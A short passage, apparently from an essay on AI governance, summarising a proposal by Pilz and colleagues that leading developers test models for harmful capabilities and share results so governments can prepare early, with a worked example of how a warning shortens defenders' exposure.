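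Pilz and colleagues want leading developers to test their models for harmful capabilities, assess what would happen if those capabilities spread, and share the results, so that governments could begin preparing when a closed model first becomes dangerous instead of when an open one appears. In the earlier example, defenders who started two months late were exposed for ten months. A prompt warning would have shortened that by two months, half as much as the four-month lag did. If a capability has no workable defence, a warning gives governments time only to restrict it, and falling training costs limit how long they can do that.
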